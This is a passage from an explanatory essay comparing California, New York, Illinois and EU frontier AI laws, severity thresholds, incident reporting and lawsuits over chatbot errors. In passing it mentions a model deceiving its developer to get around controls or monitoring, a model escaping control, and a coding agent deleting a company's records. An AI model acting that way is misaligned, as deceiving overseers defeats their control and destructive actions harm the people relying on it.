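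New York's original RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 or more people or at least a billion dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amended version, which uses California's threshold of more than 50 people. Most of the changes were meant to align the two states' laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Uniformity helps companies that must obey both laws, but it isn't a reason for choosing 50 in the first place. Illinois used the same number in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is separate from SB 3444, the proposal to limit lawsuits. Some summaries are out of date, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which still gives New York's threshold as 100.

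Economists can compare 50 deaths with a billion dollars by using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies set their own figures, and $13.7 million is the Department of Transportation's value for 2024.

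At that rate, 51 deaths come to about 700 million dollars and a billion dollars corresponds to about 73 deaths, so the two thresholds are closer than they look. With the earlier threshold of 100, the deaths would have come to nearly 1.4 billion dollars, so the change to 50 moved the casualty threshold from above the financial one to below it. The thresholds are further apart for injuries, because the department values a serious injury at roughly a tenth of a death, which makes 51 of them worth only about 70 million dollars. The attack that killed 40 people and destroyed 900 million dollars' worth of property wouldn't qualify, even though it would come to about 1.45 billion dollars on this scale, well above either threshold.

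The $1 billion damage threshold will also fall in real terms, because SB 53 dropped the adjustment for inflation. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The responsible agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their state's law.

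For advance duties, though, the exact numbers may not matter much. A developer that tests whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen would run the same tests whether the threshold was 50 or 100 people, because no test can show that a model could help kill 60 people but not 110. The choice of pathways has a much bigger effect on what developers have to do.

### The duties in the three states

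Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

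When a large developer releases a frontier model or substantially changes one, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, smaller developers that ignore these duties don't face the main civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

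| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
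| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three laws differ so little that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them together a de facto national standard. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the text that the Illinois Senate passed, large developers' transparency reports in 2027 must include assessments made under a framework that the state doesn't require until 2028. Companies that already have a framework for California can use that one.

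Nearly all these duties depend on the same definition, so they don't cover what it leaves out. A developer can publish a complete framework without mentioning medical doses or deleted files. The transparency report is a partial exception, since it must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. Few people read such a document before asking a question, but the man who asked about his heart medicine could have checked whether the developer intended the model for medical advice.

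Once a company publishes a framework, it must follow it, so a company that promises a precaution and then skips it breaks the law. This partly answers the objection that disclosure forces nobody to spend money. But the fines are low. For the developer with 10 billion dollars in assets, a 30-million-dollar precaution was worth only 5 million. If its framework promised the precaution, fines would have to reach 25 million dollars to make keeping the promise the cheaper choice. That would take 25 separate violations in California, or nine in New York or Illinois. Under New York's original maximums of 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones, two would have been enough.

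Industry groups think even the lower fines are too high. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that SB 53 could impose a million-dollar fine for "a possible paperwork error", and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct violations. A million dollars is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a paperwork error should cost far less. The greater weakness is that a million dollars is a minor expense for a large company that breaks a serious promise.

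Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, and New York's original RAISE Act required them every year, but both states removed the requirement.

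An audit will make it harder for a developer to publish a framework and then ignore it, but won't necessarily show whether the framework is any good. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports on whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the promised precautions would stop a determined attacker, so a developer could receive a clean report by keeping every promise in a weak framework.

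### Incidents that developers must report

A *critical safety incident* is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. The three laws list the same four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or copies them, without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
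3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A developer may therefore have to file a report long before 50 people have been hurt. One injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. Deception is the only listed incident that requires no harm.

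The Assembly committee wrote that reporting should help to identify problems before they become catastrophes, but the final list is poorly suited to that. The July draft would have required a developer to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. Now the developer can wait until someone has been injured, and it may never learn of the injury because a thief can run the stolen model on computers that the developer cannot see. The committee's summary lists this change among the concessions to the bill's opponents. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to report thefts, failures of important controls and unrequested autonomous behaviour whenever they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

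The narrower list also leaves out many near misses. If an escape like the one Representative Houchin cited injured nobody, these state laws would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. The same would be true if an escaped model destroyed $900 million worth of property without hurting anyone. The July draft would have covered that case, because property damage from a loss of control was enough under that version.

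California's whistleblower protections still use a broader list, which includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage. That list helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

The wording is somewhat unclear about attacks that partly fail. Suppose a model gives expert help with a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but its release kills ten people. This could count as a catastrophic risk that has materialized, because the danger was of the kind the definition covers and it caused harm. Alternatively, the harm itself may have to pass the threshold. The first reading better fits the purpose of early warning, and a cautious developer would report the attack under either one.

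The developer clearly would not have to report the death from the single overdose, because a model that gives a wrong answer to a question is not out of control in any usual sense. It would not have to report the other deaths among the sixty overdoses either, even after it had noticed the pattern.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, which leaves less room to delay by continuing to investigate. The industry groups argued that even 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts, but the laws reduce this problem by allowing a developer to send a short statement first and amend it later.

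Members of the public can also report incidents, but the agencies only have to review reports from developers. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the separate duty to submit summaries of internal-use assessments.

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but there is little public evidence of how it works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summary is not due until 2027. New York's will follow in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A fine would be more visible because the attorney general has to sue to collect it. The comparisons of the state laws by Cooley, Davis Wright Tremaine and Levi and colleagues, published between spring and summer 2026, mention no penalties under SB 53, but they were about the new laws, not enforcement.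 California's first summary should show how many incidents the state has reviewed, but only in combined figures without company names.

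## The case for grading duties by use and reach, and the EU AI Act

A second view is that advance duties should apply even when the possible harm is well short of a catastrophe, and should become stricter as a system's uses become more dangerous and its users more numerous. A shop's chatbot would have light duties, and a tool that recommends medical doses would have heavier ones, especially if millions of people relied on it. The EU's AI Act is the law closest to this view, although it grades duties by use more than by reach, and its main rules on dangerous uses don't apply yet.

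### Why start below a catastrophe?

Governor Newsom made the best-known American statement of this view when he vetoed California's first frontier bill. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but not to smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

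The objection is strong for medical errors. A company could train a small model to recommend doses for far less than SB 1047's threshold of 100 million dollars, and the model could still harm patients in every hospital that bought it. But the objection is weak for the pathogen release. The man who wants a pathogen uses the same chat window as a student doing homework, so the setting reveals very little about the risk, which depends on how much the model can help him.

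Newsom did not follow his own argument very far. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, regardless of their use. He may have thought that rules about use belonged in other statutes, since he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto.

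Critics outside government had complained about the focus on catastrophe before any of these laws existed. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had earlier written a paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. That October, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions, protested that the British government's AI safety summit had marginalised the people AI affected most. Neither group was discussing a severity threshold, and a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm. But political attention is limited, and legislators who have passed a law on catastrophe may feel they have dealt with AI.

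A better argument compares expected harm. Suppose that a model's wrong answers about doses will kill about 40 people a year, each in a separate accident, and that the same model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000. On average, the wrong answers kill four times as many people (40 a year against 10). Yet under the Californian definition, the developer has to plan for the catastrophe and has no duty concerning the wrong answers.

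A supporter of SB 53 can reply that wrong doses are easier to notice and correct. That is a good reason for stricter duties against catastrophe, the rarer danger, but it doesn't explain why there should be no duties against the more common one.

### Aviation's classes and the OECD's ladder

Aviation regulators have graded safety requirements by severity for decades. A manufacturer that wants approval for a new airliner must work out how its systems could fail, classify each failure by its effect, and show that the failure is rare enough for its class. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart gives these limits:

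| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A crew under significant strain, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

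The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore decided that system faults in a new design should cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which left one in a billion flight hours for each. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

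This system limits even minor failures, so manufacturers cannot ignore small harms, but the limit for a catastrophic failure is a million times stricter. Under a graded system, most of the effort can therefore go to preventing catastrophe, which addresses the worry that such a system would treat a refund error and a pathogen alike.

Aviation sets its limits by severity and not by reach, so they are the same for a fleet of ten aircraft and a fleet of a thousand. For AI, reach could make an enormous difference to the harm. Suppose a model gives a lethal answer to one in every 10 million questions about medicines. If people ask it a million such questions a year, it will give about one lethal answer every ten years. If they ask it a billion, it will give about 100 every year. To cause no more harm at a billion questions a year than at a million, it would need an error rate of one in 10 billion.

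Aircraft engineers reach such low failure rates partly by duplicating parts. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A second copy of the same AI model would provide much less protection, because it would probably make the same mistake. Aviation is a good precedent for grading duties, but its methods of meeting the strictest limits therefore do not transfer easily to AI.

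In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined four levels of severity for AI. The lowest is an *AI hazard*, which could plausibly lead to an AI incident. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury or property damage. It becomes a *serious AI incident* if somebody dies or the harm is otherwise grave. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

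The single overdose and the pathogen release are both serious incidents on this ladder. Whether the pathogen release is also a disaster depends on where it happens, because 200 dying patients would overwhelm the hospitals of a small island but not those of a large city. This is a sensible way to classify a disaster afterwards but would be a poor trigger for advance duties, because a developer testing a model cannot know which hospitals will receive the victims. The OECD attaches no duties to its ladder, but the European Commission (2025), in draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, seeks to align the AI Act's reporting with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

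### How the AI Act grades uses

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies most AI by what people use it for. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and one product can fall under several sets of rules at once.

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI altogether. Companies may not, for example, use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, or to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

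The new bans cover systems whose makers never intended such images, if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has no reasonable safeguards against them. In effect, the bans require makers to install safeguards in advance against a harm that may have only one victim. Legislators can evidently require precautions against a harm without setting a minimum number of casualties.

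The next group is *high-risk* uses, which the Act permits under strict conditions. *Annex III* lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An AI system that sifts job applications, sets the price of health insurance or decides which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a medical device is also high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems appropriately accurate.

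These duties can cover accidents that the American definitions leave out. For example, an AI agent that protected a power grid from overloads would be high-risk. The 2026 amendment narrows this somewhat, because a system now counts as performing a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. That may exclude an agent that only makes the grid more efficient. But a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

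For many other systems the main duty is transparency. Providers must make clear that a chatbot is a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, pictures or sound as artificial. The customer with the sofa would then know that she was dealing with a machine, but not that its answer about refunds was wrong.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Grading by use is difficult when a model has no particular use, so the Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must document how a model works, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

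Developers of models with *systemic risk* have heavier duties. Under the legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread on a large scale through the products and services that use the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident.

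The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two routes by which a model can enter this category:

1. It has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.
2. The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, even if it took less computing power to train.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities create no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes, though the European Parliament or the member states can object. Changing California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, requires a new law.

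Reach matters most when the European Commission designates a model. The criteria include the number of registered users, and the Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. A designation could therefore cover a smaller coding agent that thousands of companies rely on.

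Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the additional duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. The duty to reduce risks goes further than SB 53, which mainly requires a company to publish a plan and keep to it.

The difference is smaller in practice because of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply. A company that signs it decides which level of risk is acceptable, although it has to justify the decision. A signatory must always consider four risks:

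- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale or targeted efforts to distort people's beliefs or behaviour.

Apart from manipulation, this list is close to California's. The Code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, but gives them much more discretion over these. European law grades ordinary systems by use, while its rules for the most advanced models focus on roughly the same dangers as American law.

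### What applies now

The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation.

| Part of the Act | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 |
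| Transparency duties | August 2026, with more time to mark artificial content for systems already on sale |
| Bans on sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 December 2027, previously August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously August 2027 |

The duties in the middle of the scale therefore do not apply yet. The bans apply, and so do the duties on chatbots and the most advanced models, but a company that sells AI for screening job applicants will have no high-risk duties for another year. Even then, a system already on sale will be exempt until its provider changes the design significantly. Public authorities' systems have a final deadline of August 2030.

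Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order precautions and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

These penalties are much larger than the American ones. In the earlier example, a developer would keep its promise to take a precaution only if the fines totalled at least 25 million dollars. If one euro equals one dollar, a single European fine could reach that amount for any company with a turnover above about 833 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined 600 million.

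The European Commission does not seem eager to use these powers. In its explanation of the change, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. It had already been holding such discussions for a year, and says that in one important way "nothing changes in August". Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, though Meta declined when the Code was published. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

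Discussions may well improve companies' practices faster than a long legal case would. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has fixed a problem or persuaded officials to wait.

### Serious incidents begin with one death

The Act's reporting rules have a much lower threshold than its definition of systemic risk. A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

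- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems and developers of models with systemic risk must report these events. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers of high-risk systems normally have at most 15 days to report after they or the business using the system become aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a *widespread infringement* (roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries). A provider can send an incomplete report first. These deadlines will have little effect until December 2027, because no system has to count as high-risk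 before then.

The Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories two days to report harm to infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Under the American laws, a developer may wait to report a theft until the stolen model has injured someone.

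Such a broad definition could produce many trivial reports. To prevent this, the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems counts a breach of fundamental rights only if it is significant and large-scale, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. Whether harm to property is serious depends on factors such as the economic impact and whether the damage is permanent. The guidance does not cover developers of models with systemic risk, who have to rely on the Act and the Code.

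### The five events under the Act

The table assumes that each event happened in the EU and involved a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

| Event | High-risk use? | Would the danger be a systemic risk? | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund error | No | No | No |
| Single overdose | No, unless the provider sold it as a medical tool | No | Yes |
| Sixty overdoses | No, with the same exception | Arguable | Yes |
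| Deleted data | No | Arguable | Probably |
| Pathogen release | No | Yes | Yes |

In the refund case, the company's only duty under the Act is to tell the customer that the chatbot is a machine, and she would need to use consumer law to recover her 800 dollars.

The single overdose shows both the advantage of the Act and its main gap. On its plain wording, the Act would require a developer that learned of the death to report it, whereas the American frontier laws would not. But the high-risk rules depend on what the provider intends a system to do, and the man asked an ordinary chatbot. If a company had sold the same model as a tool for calculating doses, the tool would probably have been a medical device, and from August 2028 its maker would have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy and oversight. A developer can therefore avoid those requirements by not presenting its chatbot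 as a medical product, even if the chatbot gives the same wrong answer and the developer knows that many people ask it about medicines.

After the sixty overdoses, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) might receive several reports of the same error and notice the pattern, but only if families or doctors connected the deaths with the model and told the developer. Under the Act, the developer would also have to report possible corrective measures, so recording a death would not be enough.

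Deleting the data would probably count as serious harm to property, because the company lost two billion dollars' worth of records and had no backup. But a coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, so any advance duty would have to come from the rules on systemic risk. The Code's loss-of-control category covers people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model, and a misread instruction fits that only loosely. The pathogen release clearly falls under the systemic-risk rules, because help with biological weapons is on the Code's list.

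Among these events, the Act imposes its clearest advance duties for the pathogen, much as California does. The two laws differ more in reporting, where Europe includes individual deaths.

### Does the Act confuse the risk with the models?

Under the Act, the danger behind the sixty overdoses is a systemic risk only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, a requirement that is disputed. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act confuses a kind of risk with the set of models it regulates, because the requirement implies that only the most advanced models can create systemic risks. They point out that older and smaller models have already done widespread harm, for instance by producing sexual images of real people.

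They consider three meanings that "specific" could have:

1. The whole category of danger must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also assist cyberattacks and spread false information.
2. The level of danger must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if a new model helped an attacker much more than an old one did.
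3. The danger must come from an ability that advanced models have, even if others have it too. Writing text would be enough, so false answers could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader definition like the third, but conclude that the second best fits the Act and the Commission's guidelines. Wrong answers fit the second definition awkwardly, because better models generally make fewer of them, so the risk is hard to call specific to the best models. One study they cite found invented information in 40% of outputs from GPT-3.5 and 29% from GPT-4, both now old models.

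Hacker and colleagues also consider a counter-argument. A better model may be wrong less often but more convincing when it is, so people may be more likely to act on its mistakes. In an invented example, an old model gives a wrong dose in 4% of answers and users follow a tenth of those, while a new model is wrong in 1% and users follow half. The old model causes 40 dangerous decisions per 10,000 answers and the new one causes 50. They call this argument a "narrow road" to including false answers, because it depends on how users behave in each setting.

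Reach could matter more than persuasiveness. If users followed wrong doses equally often from both models but asked the new one ten times as many questions, the new model would still cause two and a half times as much harm. This creates a legal difficulty because the increase comes from the model's popularity and not directly from its capabilities. The definition mentions reach, but only as one way for a risk to affect the market. Lawmakers who took reach seriously would treat it as a sufficient reason for separate duties.

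The EU's Digital Services Act already does something like this. It places duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they use. These companies must assess risks to public health, fundamental rights and elections, among other things. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, and support applying it to ChatGPT's search feature. The Digital Services Act would not cover a chatbot that did not qualify as a platform or search engine, however popular it was.

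The European Commission's explanation suggests a partial reply to the criticism. The Commission says systemic risks can come from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact", and its power to designate smaller models supports this reading. The Commission may be able to designate an older model because of its impact, but the developer's duties still concern risks that the Act defines by the capabilities of the most advanced models.

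Hacker and colleagues also warn that a model could lose its status when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. The computing threshold limits this, since a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train stays above the threshold no matter how good later models are. Its developer could still contest the presumption, however.

They propose that the law define systemic risk by the scale and nature of the harm, and separately state which developers have duties, perhaps using computing power or company size. Exempting small companies would still be a legitimate policy, but it would clearly not be a finding that their models were safe. The same separation would make American law clearer, since a threshold of 10^26 operations determines who has duties but is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

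### Cost and vagueness

The main practical objection to grading by use is that it needs detailed rules for many different activities. A regulator has to decide what adequate accuracy means for an exam marker, a credit check and an ambulance dispatcher, whereas a law on catastrophe can cover just a few dangers. The EU's legislators concede part of this in the July amendment, where they say that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

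Colorado had similar trouble with a 2024 law that required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. Businesses complained about the burden, and in 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026 so they had time to negotiate changes.

Defenders of grading can partly blame the delays in Europe on poor preparation, but writing standards for so many uses is a large part of the principle, and it was always likely to be slow. Their better reply is that the Act could grade by reach more than it does. If meeting the high-risk rules costs a provider 300,000 euros, a provider with 5,000 customers would have to charge each of them 60 euros to cover it, while one with 50 customers would have to charge each 6,000 euros. The amendment helps by extending simpler paperwork and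 lower caps on fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than 150 million euros. However, company size is only a rough guide to how many people a system affects, since a small company may sell a tool that decides thousands of job applications.

Other governments have been slow to copy the Act's duties on model developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. None of the other 19 imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and only 22% of all the provisions in the study were in binding law. The study also discusses policy analyst Anton Leicht's criticism that the Act has faltered because of repeated delays and the political difficulty of enforcing it against American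 companies. The evidence is consistent with his view that such laws are hard to sustain from outside the United States, but it gives less indication of whether the duties would work in a country that hosts the developers.

The other common complaint is vagueness. Companies can count 51 casualties, but they cannot calculate whether an impact is "significant" or harm to property is "serious", and they may face very large fines if they guess wrong. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies as a key problem that the threshold for serious incidents is hard to apply uniformly. According to the amendment, the original definition of a safety component was also too unclear for providers to know whether it covered their systems.

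The American laws are less precise than their numbers make them look, because a developer still has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". A precise threshold can also be arbitrary, as when a rule treats 50 deaths and 51 differently. Vague words become clearer as officials publish guidance and courts decide cases, but a badly chosen number stays wrong until somebody changes it. This last argument is weaker in a law's first years, when companies have to comply before much guidance exists.

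Reporting is probably the easiest part of the European approach for other countries to adopt, because an individual death is a clear trigger and a report costs much less than a new safety system. But the reporting rules leave out smaller harms. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act that found no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. If the sixty patients had survived with mild symptoms, the developer would have had nothing to report in either California or the EU. Other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive, cover compensation for those who were seriously hurt.

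## How courts and consumer agencies handle wrong answers

In most places, no special AI law compensates a person harmed by a wrong answer. The victim has to use older rules about careless statements, dangerous products, damaged reputations or misleading business practices. The details vary between countries and American states, but the usual requirements are these:

| Claim | What the claimant has to prove | Example |
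|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, on which the claimant reasonably relied at a loss | A chatbot misstates its owner's refund policy |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty, did not take reasonable care, and so caused an injury | A developer ignores a known error in medical answers |
| Product defect | A product's design, manufacture or warnings made it unreasonably dangerous, and this caused an injury | An app lacks an obvious safeguard |
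| Defamation | A false and damaging statement about the claimant reached somebody else, and the defendant was at fault | A search summary accuses a firm of fraud |
| Unfair or deceptive practice | A business misled consumers about something that mattered to them, or caused substantial injury they couldn't reasonably avoid | A company exaggerates its model's accuracy |

None of these claims requires the harm to reach a minimum severity. Government agencies bring many of the cases about unfair or deceptive practices, and victims bring the rest.

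### A refund from Air Canada

A real case closely resembles the refund error. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

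In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid for the flights and what they should have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

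The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly by relying on contract terms it didn't produce, so a company with a clear exclusion clause might do better. But the argument that the machine is responsible for itself has not gained acceptance. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

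### False statements about other people

Cases in which a business misinforms customers about its own policy are easy. Defamation cases are harder because the person the output describes may have no dealings with the developer, and the reader may not believe the output.

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists three independent reasons for the ruling. They concerned what a reader would have believed, whether OpenAI was at fault and whether Walters had suffered any damage.

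On the first point, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about mistakes. According to Clay Calvert of AEI, ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the link he supplied. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would invent things. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

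In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the case was too weak to be very instructive. But he points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims like this one, there is little left to litigate. He also worries about judging fault by industry practice, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard it would be judged by.

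The reasoning about disclaimers is sound for a sceptical journalist, but much less so for a reader who believes the answer and acts on it. The disclaimers also warn only the user, and Walters never agreed to accept the risk of ChatGPT's mistakes about him.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a better case. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google results that the company had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. In its complaint against Google, the company alleges that AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, cited sources that didn't contain the accusation.

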